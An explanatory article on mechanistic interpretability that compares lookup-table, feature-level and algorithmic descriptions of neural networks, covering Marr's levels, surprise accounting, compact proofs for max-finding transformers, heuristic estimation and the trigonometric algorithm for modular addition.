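# Levels of description for neural network behaviour: algorithms, features and lookup tables

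## Three ways to describe what a network does, and how to score them

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another. What it computes depends on its weights, which a training procedure starts at random values and adjusts using examples until the outputs are right often enough. Anyone who has the weights can recompute every step exactly for any input, but the people who trained the network usually cannot say how it does its task. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain this. Some of its researchers look for a short algorithm. Others list the properties of the input that the network represents and work out how these affect one another. If both approaches fail, researchers can still describe the network with a table of its inputs and outputs.

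### The parts of a network

A network computes in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input. In the simplest kind of layer, each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. "Activation" can also mean the output of a whole layer on a given input, which is a list of numbers, or vector. One can picture this vector as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron.

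Most language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). A transformer keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. Every layer adds its output to this vector. Attention layers carry information from one position to another, while MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each position separately through a layer of neurons. The model uses the final vector to compute a probability for every possible next token.

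A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, usually as a neuron or a direction in activation space. Some researchers find such directions with a second network, a sparse autoencoder. Researchers often study what a neuron or direction does through ablation, which means removing its activation or replacing it with another value and seeing how the output changes.

### One sum, three descriptions

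Suppose a network has learned to add two whole numbers from 0 to 99 and gets every sum right. It has 100 × 100 = 10,000 possible inputs.

A lookup-table description pairs each of the 10,000 inputs with the network's output, such as 47 + 28 with 75. Checking it takes 10,000 runs of the network. The table cannot be wrong about these inputs, but it doesn't cover any others or describe what happens between input and output.

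A feature-level description is an account of which properties the network represents and how they affect one another and the output. For 47 + 28, the features might include "the first number ends in 7", "the second number ends in 8", "the answer ends in 5" and "the answer lies in the seventies". The first two together activate "the answer ends in 5", which combines with "the answer lies in the seventies" to give 75. Such an account can be correct but incomplete. "The answer ends in 5" holds for 1,000 of the 10,000 inputs, and on its own it leaves twenty possible answers, from 5 to 195.

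An algorithmic description is a short procedure with named intermediate quantities. Here it could be the method children learn at school, which adds the units digits, keeps the last digit of the sum, carries 1 if the sum exceeds 9, and then adds the tens digits and the carry. For 47 + 28, the units sum to 15, so the last digit is 5 and the carry is 1. The tens then sum to 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. This procedure covers all 10,000 inputs. With one more pass it also covers three-digit numbers, for which a table would need a million rows.

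The procedure is also the riskiest of the three, because a network can get every sum right without computing a carry. Anyone who proposes it therefore has to find the carry in the activations and test it. If the network follows the school method, setting the carry to zero should lower the answer by ten on the 4,500 inputs whose units digits add up to ten or more, and leave the other 5,500 answers unchanged. If 47 + 28 still comes out as 75, either the network also stores the carry somewhere else or it does not use the school method, even if the procedure predicts its answers well.

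Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the two standards separate names. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness when it yields the same outputs as the model. It has explanatory faithfulness to the extent that the intermediate values it prescribes at each layer match the model's activations. Here, "faithfulness" alone means explanatory faithfulness, the stricter standard.

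### What always exists, and what may not

Any finite set of inputs has a complete lookup table, which can in principle be made by running the network on each input and recording the output. This works even if the network is complex and nobody understands it, though the table may be far too large to write down. For example, a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs of ten tokens each, too many for any computer to run.

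A second kind of description is also always available, but it is even less useful. For a network f and an input x, it is the trace of f(x), a full record of every multiplication, sum and activation down to the output y. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the "straightforward explanation" and point out that it is a formal proof that f(x) = y. It is perfectly accurate, but they do not count it as a good explanation because it is as long as the computation itself and contains no concept that a reader could apply to the next input.

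Does a short and informative description exist as well? It need not. Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, works from a formal definition of an algorithm: a finite graph whose edges carry the names of operations on some kind of data. A program implements the algorithm if one can build the program by putting a suitable subprogram in place of each edge. Seiller then fixes a function f that grows more slowly than its argument, so that f(n)/n goes to zero, and says that a program P has a succinct algorithm A if

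size(A) ≤ f(size(P)).

The share of programs of size n that have a succinct algorithm tends to zero as n grows, because there are far fewer short descriptions than programs. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs of 1,000 bits but fewer than 2¹⁰¹ descriptions of 100 bits or less. If each description specifies one program, fewer than one program in 2⁸⁹⁹ can have a description that short.

Under Seiller's definition, many programs implement the same algorithm, so the counting works only if a fixed procedure turns each algorithm into one program. Without that condition, a graph with a single edge labelled "run the whole network" would be a succinct algorithm for every network. Seiller addresses a similar trick, in which someone lists all of a network's matrices in order and calls the list its algorithm. Seiller replies that such a list specifies the computation but does not describe it abstractly enough to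 inform anyone.

We can conclude less about trained networks from this result than its wording suggests. It concerns programs in general, whereas training selects weights that do well on highly regular data rather than picking programs at random. Seiller leaves open whether trained networks have succinct algorithms that someone could recover, but given the proposition, we can't simply assume that they do.

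A program can also implement more than one algorithm. Seiller's example is Euclid's method for the greatest common divisor, which some textbooks write with repeated subtraction and others with a single "remainder" operation. Any program that implements the subtraction version also implements the remainder version, but the reverse is not true, because a program can compute remainders by other means. The same holds for the addition network. "Add the units digits" is one step of the school method, and a network might carry out that step with a memorised list of 100 single-digit sums, making a small lookup table part of the algorithm.

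### Looking up an answer and computing it

So far the table has been a description that an investigator writes down. A different question is whether the network itself works like a table. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, frames this as the difference between retrieving an output and generating it. A look-up table that stores input–output pairs in advance can reproduce any finite function that a system can compute by processing representations. We therefore can't tell such a system from a table by comparing their answers on a finite list of known inputs.

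They differ on new inputs. A multiplication table from 1 × 1 to 12 × 12 does not contain 13 × 12, but a system that represents numbers and has a method for combining them should be able to calculate it. Yetman's main evidence of this sort is a 2023 experiment by Li and colleagues, who trained a language model, Othello-GPT, only on move sequences from the board game Othello. Its moves were legal 99.99% of the time. The team then retrained it on data that left out a quarter of the game tree and tested it on ordinary games, including positions from the missing part. It still made legal moves 99.98% of the time, which a table of memorised sequences could hardly explain.

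Yetman argues that success on unfamiliar inputs makes the table view implausible in these cases but does not prove that the model uses representations. For Yetman, an internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour to do with the feature, and the state plays a causal part in producing that behaviour. Yetman presents these conditions as jointly sufficient, not as a definition. An activation that correlates with the carry but that no later layer uses does not represent the carry in this sense, though it is a common mistake to think it does.

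One objection is that language models are fuzzy hash tables, which group similar inputs together and return a shared answer. Suppose a translation system stores "kitten" by its pairs of neighbouring letters, alongside the French *chaton*. When it receives the unfamiliar word "kitty", the letter pairs match that group best, so it returns *chaton*. Yetman replies that the groups are themselves learned representations of features of the input, so this is a form of representational processing rather than an alternative to it. The reply seems right, but it leaves room for a system that represents features and then uses them to look up its answer in a table. Such a system can't be classified as only lookup or only computation.

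A lookup table can therefore be a poor description of one network and a good description of another. If a network adds by the school method, a table of 10,000 sums is accurate but leaves out the method. Such a table may be a nearly complete description of a network that has memorised 10,000 unrelated facts.

### Marr's three levels

The idea that one system can have several correct descriptions is older than interpretability research. Its standard form comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, who explained it in his book *Vision* (1982) using the example of a supermarket cash register.

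The computational level covers what the device does and why. The cash register adds rather than multiplies because of what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the total stays the same if the goods are reordered or split into two piles, and returning an item cancels its price. Marr notes that these conditions together define addition. The level of representation and algorithm covers how the device represents numbers and the steps it takes from input to output. Arabic numerals with carrying are one choice among many. The implementation level covers the physical device, and it is separate because a child with a pencil and a machine with transistors can carry out the same algorithm.

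Marr held that the levels are only loosely coupled, so settling one leaves a wide choice at the others. The choice of representation still matters, because every representation makes some information explicit and other information harder to recover. Arabic numerals make it easy to see whether a number is a power of 10 but hard to see whether it is a power of 2, and binary does the reverse. Marr also suggested that algorithms can be told apart by their mistakes, without looking inside the system, because different algorithms fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits. Marr and Tomaso Poggio gave up their first account of how the brain matches the images from the two eyes on evidence of this kind, but kept their theory of what the brain computes.

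An algorithmic description of a network belongs to Marr's middle level, since it answers his "how". Feature-level descriptions mostly belong there too, because they describe what the network represents. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) divides the level in the same way, into semantic interpretation (which properties the network represents and uses) and algorithmic interpretation (which operations it performs on them). A feature also belongs partly to the implementation level, because the investigator has to identify it with a particular neuron or direction.

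The table fits Marr's levels badly because it records inputs and outputs, which gives the "what" of the computational level but not the "why". Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, ask for both in a computational description. In their example, factual recall, they formally specify the task as completing a triple of subject, relation and attribute, such as France, capital, Paris. They then add the reason why a model would come to do it, for instance that its users expect true answers. The table's 10,000 sums obey all of Marr's shopping rules, but a reader has to compare rows to discover that order makes no difference. If someone claims that the network stores and retrieves the rows, the table becomes a hypothesis about the algorithm, which is a different level.

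The trace belongs to the implementation level, and investigators already know nearly everything about an artificial network's implementation. Davies and Khakzar observe that without some interpretation, we can apply Marr's scheme to a trained network only trivially, by calling the vectors the representations and the run from input to output the algorithm, which teaches us nothing.

The borders between the levels are not sharp in practice. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) places what it calls an "abstract algorithm" at the computational level, and uses Marr's levels to explain why earlier analyses of that task disagreed. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) restates the middle level as the representations and algorithms that approximate the ideal solution. Unlike a cash register, which adds exactly, trained networks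 very often only approximate their tasks. Descriptions of the networks are approximate too, so one has to decide how much accuracy to give up for brevity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think this depends on the purpose, since someone who wants guarantees about a safety-critical system needs more precision than someone who wants to monitor or steer it.

### Counting surprise in bits

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical work on AI alignment, has proposed a way to measure length and accuracy on one scale. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* uses the information-theoretic measure of surprise. An event of probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing heads has a surprise of one bit. ARC then asks how surprising a network's behaviour remains after someone has explained it.

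Total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The surprise of the explanation counts the things that must be true of the network, for no reason already given, for the explanation to apply. The surprise given the explanation measures how unlikely the behaviour still is once the explanation is accepted. ARC compares the first term to the length of a mathematical proof about a network and the second to the tightness of the bound it proves, but both terms have the advantage of being measured in bits. The explanation doesn't have to be a proof, so it can treat whatever nobody has examined yet as random, just as we expect a tenth of the decimal digits of π to be zeros. Someone who later finds more structure can revise it.

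ARC's example is a small logic circuit rather than a neural network. Eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE, feed a tree of seven AND and OR gates in the top half of the circuit, and the same inputs feed a second tree of seven in the bottom half. A final OR gate combines the two results. NOT gates sit on some of the wires. The circuit looks random, yet its output is TRUE for every input.

The circuit has 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs, and its output on each could be TRUE or FALSE. Without an explanation, each output carries one bit of surprise, for a total of 256 bits, one for each row of the circuit's lookup table.

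Suppose we glance at the circuit and notice only that the final gate is an OR. An OR gate gives TRUE for three of the four combinations of its two inputs, so on random inputs it gives TRUE with probability 0.75. Each of the 256 results now takes log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits, which comes to 106.25 bits for all of them. Specifying that the gate is an OR takes one more bit, because it could as easily have been an AND. The total is 107.25 bits, less than half the previous total.

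The next step adds the NOT gates to the explanation. Every wire into a gate in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. In each of the eight pairs of wires at the input end, exactly one wire has a NOT gate. In each of the seven pairs further in, either both wires have one or neither does. So the two halves start from exactly opposite values. If one half has an AND where the other has an OR, the results remain opposite; if both have the same gate, the results of the first layer agree as often as they differ. The explanation doesn't yet include the pattern of ANDs and ORs, so it treats them as coin flips, and the correlation between the halves shrinks from −1 to −0.5, −0.25 and finally −0.125 at the last gate. The chance that both inputs to that gate are FALSE is then (1 − 0.125)/4 = 0.21875, down from 0.25, and the chance of a TRUE output rises to 0.78125. That leaves about 91.17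 bits. Describing the pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits, one for each of its 15 separate coincidences, and improves accuracy by barely more than 15 bits. With the bit for the OR gate, the total comes to 107.17.

The last observation justifies the extra bits. Wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. By De Morgan's laws, the negation of "a and b" is "not a, or not b", so the bottom half computes the negation of the top half. The OR of any statement and its negation is always TRUE. Specifying the seven pairs of gates takes seven more bits, after which no surprise remains.

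| What one has noticed so far | Bits in the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Someone who searched for explanations one observation at a time, and kept only those that clearly lowered the total, might have discarded the NOT gates in the third row and never reached a total of 23.

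ARC can be fairly confident that no description would score better than 23 bits, because it built the circuit itself from a random top half, a negated copy underneath, and an OR gate joining them. Barring a fluke, there is no more structure to find. For a trained network, where we lack that assurance, ARC suggests comparing the total surprise with the amount of optimisation that went into producing the behaviour, and stopping the search when the two match.

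The same scoring applies to lookup tables. When a network has memorised facts, ARC considers a table of those facts a good enough explanation of what the network does if no other explanation has a lower total surprise. Accuracy alone does not make a table acceptable. For a circuit that computes a cryptographic hash function, ARC would not expect anyone to do better than to treat the outputs as random. In practice these judgements are provisional, because "no explanation has a lower total surprise" usually means that no one has found one yet.

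Because addition has structure, an explanation of the addition network can be long and still beat a lookup table. The possible answers run from 0 to 198. If we count all 199 as equally likely, each of the 10,000 correct answers takes about 7.6 bits to record, so the table takes about 76,000. An account of how the network gets the last digit right would leave about 43,000 bits to record, and a complete account of the school method would leave none. To each remainder we have to add the length of the account itself, which includes everything about the weights that has to hold for the network to work that way. The complete account therefore beats the table if it is shorter than about 76,000 bits.

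That extra term distinguishes surprise accounting from the older principle of minimum description length, which selects the shortest model that fits the data. In the discussion under *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, a reader asked how the two differ. The author replied that, given 256 inputs that all map to TRUE, minimum description length would select a simpler circuit that ignores its input and outputs TRUE. With surprise accounting, we keep the circuit as it is and try to explain its behaviour.

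Another reader raised a more serious objection by asking why the OR gate adds only one bit. That figure assumes that the gate could only have been an AND or an OR, with even odds. There are sixteen possible two-input gates, and if all had been equally likely, specifying the OR would have taken four bits. The author agreed that the choice was somewhat arbitrary and called it an unresolved obstacle to making the method formal. The choice hardly matters for the circuit, because no sensible odds would close the gap between 23 bits and 256. But it might decide which explanation scores better for a real network, where two explanations may have similar scores and nobody knows what the weights "could have been".

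Surprise accounting also requires choosing what to explain. In the example, we know from the start that the output is always TRUE, but a safety researcher wants to find out whether a model ever does something harmful. The proposed approach is to start with a claim that sampling supports, find the explanation with the least total surprise, and see what else it implies. Someone who knew only that the circuit outputs TRUE on at least 99% of inputs would probably still find the 23-bit explanation, and could see from it that there are no exceptions. ARC has since shifted its focus. *AlgZoo*, its collection of very small networks that nobody has yet explained, keeps surprise accounting as the test of full understanding but treats that as a harder, secondary goal. The more immediate goal is to estimate a network's behaviour from its weights at least as accurately as random sampling does with the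 same amount of computation.

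## Finding the largest number: from checking every input to short proofs

One strict test of a description is whether it helps prove something about the network. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on small transformers that take four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. A computer can prove exactly how accurate such a model is by checking all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs. The team wanted to know how much shorter the proof could be if it used an understanding of how the model works.

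### How the model finds the largest number

Each model has one attention layer and no MLP layers, and its residual stream holds 32 numbers at each position. The team trained 151 models from different random starting weights. Each model trained on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the possible inputs, yet on average the models got 99.92% of all inputs right.

The model gives its answer at the last of the four positions. There the attention layer computes a score for each position and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. The conversion is exponential, so a fixed difference between two scores always produces the same ratio between their weights. The layer uses these weights to average information from the four positions and adds the result to the residual stream. The model then uses the residual stream to compute a score, called a logit, for each number from 0 to 63,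 and answers with the number that has the highest logit.

Because the model is simple, the team could multiply its matrices and split the computation into three paths. The QK (query–key) circuit sets the attention weights. The OV (output–value) circuit sets how much each number that receives attention adds to each logit. The direct path carries the last number to the output without passing through attention.

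In all 151 models, the attention score rises steadily with the size of the number, by about 1.24 per step. Each number therefore gets about 3.4 times the weight of the number just below it, almost regardless of its position or which number comes last. The OV circuit then copies the numbers attended to, and each number raises its own logit by about 22 more than it raises the average other logit. Copying is unreliable only for numbers below about 7, and this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in roughly 0.01% of inputs. The direct path has little effect. Position hardly matters either, since removing its influence on attention changed the average accuracy only from 0.9992 to 0.9993.

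This gives an algorithmic description in two steps: give larger numbers exponentially more weight, then copy the number with most of the weight. For the input 17, 3, 62, 40, the 62 gets over 600 billion times the weight of the 40. For the input 61, 61, 62, 61, the three 61s have a combined weight of 3 and the 62 has a weight of 3.4, so the 62 gets only about 53% of the attention.

### What counts as a proof

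Every theorem in the study gives a lower bound, b, on the model's accuracy over all inputs, each equally likely. Each proof has two parts. The first is a program that computes a number from a model's weights, together with a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The second is a record of running the program on one particular model, which yields b. The record is far longer than the argument, so the team measures the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations in the run.

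The argument holds for any weights, so a mistaken idea about how the model works can lead to a low b but not to a false guarantee. This makes a proof safer than an ordinary ablation, which typically sets the unexplained parts of a model to zero or to their average. Gross and colleagues describe their proofs as "pessimal" ablations, because the proofs give those parts whatever values would do the most damage. The guarantee does not yet cover the rounding that computers do, because the argument is about exact real numbers. The team left this to future work.

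### From 140 trillion operations to two million

The shortest proof states that accuracy is at least zero, which is true of any model. The brute-force proof, at the other extreme, runs the model on every input and counts the correct answers. It gives the exact accuracy but takes about 2⁴⁷, or 140 trillion, operations. It is in effect a lookup table with each row marked right or wrong, and it requires no knowledge of the model's internals.

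The next proof is called cubic because the computation it needs grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. It checks only "pure" sequences, which contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. In the earlier example, 17, 3, 62, 40, the largest number is 62 and the last is 40, which leaves 17 and 3. If the model answers 62 when both of these are 17, and also when both are 3, then it answers 62 for the mixture too, because attention takes a weighted average, and an average cannot be worse than the worst value in it.

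The full argument needs more care, because changing a number also changes the weights. Putting all the weight on the most harmful number would give a bound of zero, since a model that gives the largest number no weight can't find it. The proof therefore ties the weights to the numbers that produce them and assumes the worst case only for the order of the sequence, which the model barely uses. That leaves at most 64³ = 262,144 combinations of three numbers, each with a few variants. The cubic proof takes about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer than brute force, and guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3%.

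To reduce the proof's computation further, the team has to avoid checking every combination of three numbers. Small numbers get little attention, so the team can group all numbers at least a certain gap below the maximum and assume the most harmful effect that any of them could have. The proof then counts every input with a number inside the gap as wrong, even if the model gets it right. With a gap of 2, for instance, an input whose maximum is 62 counts as wrong if it also contains a 61. About 6% of all inputs contain a number exactly one below their maximum.

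The team also has to find the worst case for each component separately and then add them up. Suppose one component contributes +10 for a certain number and −10 for another, and a second component does the opposite. Their sum is always zero, but adding their separate minimums gives −20. If one component varies mainly with the number that both share, the team can move its average effect into the other component before taking the minimums, which removes most of this error. This step alone raised the guaranteed accuracy of the sub-cubic proof from 34.9% to 70.2%.

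The remaining proofs use the fact that the table of attention scores is almost "rank one", meaning that every row is nearly a multiple of the same row. Singular value decomposition splits a matrix into patterns of this kind, ordered by strength. In the attention table, the first pattern has a strength of about 7,800 and the second only 13, so the team can compute the first exactly and put a limit on the size of the rest.

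| Proof | Knowledge of the model that it uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy (mean ± standard deviation, 151 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | None | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 ± 0.0015 |
| Cubic | The model has three paths, and order hardly matters | 2²⁵ | 0.953 ± 0.009 |
| Sub-cubic | Also, larger numbers get more attention, whatever the last number is | 2²¹ | 0.702 ± 0.033 |
| Low-rank attention | Also, one pattern accounts for nearly all the attention scores | 2²² | 0.675 ± 0.035 |
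| Low-rank attention and direct path | Also, a simple pattern captures most of the direct path | 2²¹ | 0.610 ± 0.060 |
| Quadratic attention | As for low-rank attention, but with a cheaper limit on what the main patterns leave out | 2²¹ | 0.316 ± 0.037 |

The cubic proof clearly offers the best trade-off. It greatly reduces the number of operations and loses less than five percentage points of accuracy, while the sub-cubic proof loses another 25 points to reduce operations by a further factor of 16. The low-rank proofs don't save any operations at this size, but they reduce the computation needed to check attention and the direct path as the vocabulary grows. The team found no comparable shortcut for the OV circuit, which still accounts for most of the computation.

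The team tried 102 proof strategies in all. To measure how much understanding each one used, they counted its "unexplained dimensions", the numbers that someone would still have to read off the model after accepting the proof's assumptions about its structure. Brute force leaves about a billion of these, because each of the 64⁴ inputs has 64 logits. The cubic proof leaves 12,800, which are the entries in five tables. Shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained.

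The same strategies work for longer inputs, where brute force is infeasible. For models that find the largest of 20 numbers, the brute-force proof would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3 took. The cubic proof takes under two minutes and guarantees 88.4% accuracy on average. The team estimated the true accuracy at about 99.5% by sampling. For five and ten numbers, the cubic proof guarantees 94.1% and 91.4%.

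### Using the bound to grade the description

If a proof relies on a description of a model, the bound should be tighter when the description is closer to what the model computes. The team tested this by comparing models while keeping the type of proof fixed. The claim that attention depends only on the size of the number is more faithful for models whose attention scores are closer to rank one, and these models did get tighter bounds. In the strategy with the clearest trend, the ratio between the first and second patterns explained 41% of the variation in the bounds for four numbers, but only 22% for 20. This is suggestive evidence for the prediction, but other factors must explain much of the variation.

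When all the strategies are pooled, the relationship reverses, and proofs that use more understanding have looser bounds. Gross and colleagues explain this as an effect of compression. A shorter account of a model, even a good one, usually leaves something out, and the proof has to assume the worst case for whatever is missing. So a loose bound alone doesn't mean a description is bad. To judge the description, we have to compare its bound with those from proofs of similar length.

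Even with this complication, the method has an advantage over asking whether an explanation sounds right. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) assessed four interpretability methods against criteria from the philosophy of science, such as accuracy and simplicity. They judged compact proofs promising because the approach accounts for many of these criteria.

### Why the shortest proofs are loose

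The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. After the team removes the strongest patterns from each, the remainder looks like noise. In the model the team studied most closely, this remainder can change the difference between two numbers' scores by at most 1.85. The score rises by about 7 from one number to the next, so the remainder is too weak to reverse the order of a typical pair.

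Finding the figure of 1.85, however, requires multiplying out the four matrices, which the shortest proofs need to avoid. A method that takes less computation finds the greatest factor by which each matrix can stretch a vector and multiplies the four factors together, giving a limit of about 43. Slides from the Topos Institute (2024) give about 97 for another method, which works through the matrices one at a time. An error of 97 equals almost 14 steps, so a proof with that limit couldn't give a useful guarantee, because it couldn't rule out that 50 gets more attention than 62.

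The limits are so high because they ignore cancellation. Each entry in a product of these matrices is a sum of 32 terms, some positive and some negative. If all the terms had size 1 and random signs, the sum would typically be between 5 and 6 in size, but in the worst case it would be 32. Multiplying four matrices involves three such sums in a row, so the overestimates multiply.

A better description would help if there were a short reason why the errors cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that there often isn't one. In that case the errors just happen to be small, and the only way to prove it is to do the long calculation. Gross and colleagues call this "compounding structureless noise" and consider it a major obstacle to short proofs.

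They also acknowledge that the models have a single layer, no MLP layers and no layer normalisation, a rescaling step found in most language models. The team knows that the OV circuit copies, but had to multiply out its matrices because it couldn't explain how they do this. The team learned nothing fundamentally new about the models from the proofs, but did confirm some details, for example that the direct path hardly depends on the last number. Whether the method can work for large models is an open question, and the team thinks the answer depends largely on whether interpretability itself can.

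### ARC's alternative: estimate instead of proving

ARC funded this research but drew a more pessimistic conclusion from it. In a June 2024 post, ARC's Jacob Hilton argued that provable guarantees are unworkable for large networks because a proof has to account for every way the parts could interact, including interactions irrelevant to the behaviour being studied. Hilton's example is an image-recognition network in which a neuron that detects curves feeds into a later neuron. To guarantee how the later neuron behaves, a proof would have to show that no other neuron cancels the signal. Interpretability researchers normally assume no such neuron exists unless someone finds one.

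Proving that something has no structure is hard in mathematics generally. Hilton gives the example of π, where proving that each digit appears equally often seems out of reach. ARC therefore prefers to assume that a network has no structure beyond what someone has pointed out, and it calls the resulting best estimate a heuristic explanation. Unlike a correct proof, a heuristic explanation may need revising if someone finds structure that the earlier search missed.

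Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, applied this idea to a model of the same design that finds the largest of ten numbers. The calculation takes each possible maximum in turn. It first works out how the attention scores are distributed over random inputs, summarising each distribution by the averages of its ten deciles. It then converts the scores into attention weights and the weights into logits, treating quantities as independent wherever their true relationship is too complicated to follow. Finally, it estimates the average probability the model gives to the correct answer. The whole calculation takes about three seconds.

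For one thoroughly trained model, the estimate was 0.99992 and the true value 0.99990. The closest proved result is the cubic bound for ten numbers, which averages 0.914 for models with a true accuracy of about 0.999. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because Wu used only inputs with ten different numbers and measured the probability on the right answer, while the proofs include repeated numbers and are based on whether each answer is right. But these differences are unlikely to explain why the estimate is off by 0.00002 and the bound by more than 0.08.

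The estimate is less impressive as a measure of how often the model fails. It overstates the accuracy by only 0.00002, but that is a fifth of the model's error rate. Wu also added random noise to the weights and tested 100 of the resulting models. The estimates were still informative, but they were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average, whereas a proved bound can't overstate the accuracy. An accurate estimate also isn't necessarily a good explanation. Wu strongly suspects that this one uses too many bits to pass surprise accounting, ARC's own test.

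Wu designed the calculation by hand for one kind of model. The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *Research update* describes a general heuristic estimator as a "hypothetical algorithm", but ARC's later plans depend on having something like it. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* proposes estimating how often a model will cause a catastrophe and training the model until the estimate is low enough. The estimator has to be robust to adversarial pressure, since training might otherwise lower the estimate by exploiting its errors without making the model safer.

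Another approach, between proof and estimate, is to prove that the model does well on typical inputs and that untypical ones are rare. *Using the probabilistic method to bound the performance of toy transformers* applies this to the same task. Its example is a transformer that processes 100 coin flips and works only if between 35 and 65 of them are heads. Other results have a probability of about 0.17%, so the model could fail on all of them and still be very accurate. The guarantee would offer little protection against someone who deliberately chose untypical inputs.

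### Attempts on larger models

ARC's forecast has held up so far. Later researchers have proved useful bounds for other small networks, but those who moved on to language models could make only weaker claims.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to extend this approach, applying it to MLP layers. It studied networks that add numbers and start again from zero at a fixed limit, as a clock does. Earlier researchers had described the MLP layer of such a network by listing its response to every input, which compresses nothing. Others have since used a more detailed account of related networks that learn group operations to get tighter bounds from proofs of the same length.

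For each of these results someone had to write a proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) looks for a way to automate this step. A crosscoder is a variant of the sparse autoencoder that reconstructs the activations of many layers from a single list of features. With a general recipe for turning crosscoders into proofs, one could apply it to any model that has a crosscoder. The proposed recipe tracks the gap between the model's activations and the crosscoder's version of them from one layer to the next:

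error after a layer ≤ K × error before it + new error at that layer

Here K is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a difference between two vectors. If K were 2 for every layer, an error of 0.01 could grow to more than 10 after ten layers, even without any new errors. On a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories, the recipe gave informative bounds within a single MLP layer but none for the whole model.

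Much of the new error arises because several features act on the same neuron. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature supplied on average only 30% of the total feature input to a neuron. When the researchers penalised this overlap during training, the share rose to 60% with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. So it may be possible to learn features that make proofs easier, but the improvement was not enough to produce a useful bound for the whole model.

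Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, reached the scale of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by changing the model and narrowing the claim. Somani removed layer normalisation from a modified transformer and replaced the relevant attention head with a short program. An automated solver then verified a small circuit for closing quotation marks on a fixed list of 1,280 prompts. Running the circuit would be enough to check its outputs on a list this short. The solver also proved that the result holds under any sufficiently small change to the final activations, which can't be checked by running the circuit because there are infinitely many such changes.

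*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also aims at models of this size and has a partial answer to compounding errors. Layer normalisation rescales a vector of d numbers so that their squares add up to d. This means none of them can exceed √(d − 1) times a fixed scaling factor, however large the errors in earlier layers were. For a layer of width 768, the cap is about 28 times the scaling factor, which is loose but doesn't grow with depth. The paper's certificates cover small neighbourhoods around individual inputs, so they can show that a finding about one prompt also holds for slight variations of it, but they don't put a lower limit on the model's accuracy across all prompts.

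## Modular addition: one task, several algorithms

All 151 models that find the largest number work the same way. Modular addition is about as simple, but networks that get every answer right can compute it in different ways.

Addition modulo p means adding two whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 and keeping the remainder after dividing the sum by p. A clock face works modulo 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

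### Adding with waves

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, with one attention layer and one MLP layer of 512 neurons, to add modulo 113. It takes two numbers and an equals sign as input and computes a logit for each of the 113 possible answers. A complete lookup table for this task has 113² = 12,769 rows. They trained the network on a random 30% of these rows, and it learned to answer the rest correctly too.

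The network represents each number from 0 to p − 1 as a point on a circle, using the cosine and sine of the point's angle as its coordinates. It does this at several frequencies. The circle has p evenly spaced places, and at frequency k each number is k places past the one before it, so the number a has the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p.

The attention and MLP layers then combine the two inputs according to the standard formulas for adding angles:

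cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The network doesn't have to compute the remainder separately, because a full turn leads back to the starting point. Finally, the output weights give each candidate answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is at its maximum of 1 when c is correct. The network sums these scores over its frequencies.

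Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, which is 2. At frequency 1, each step is about 51.4°, so 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. Their cosines are −0.22 and −0.90, and their sines are −0.97 and −0.43. The formulas give a cosine of −0.22 and a sine of 0.97 for the sum. These belong to the angle 102.9°, which is two steps from zero and therefore the position of 2. The candidates score as follows:

| Candidate answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Total |
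|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

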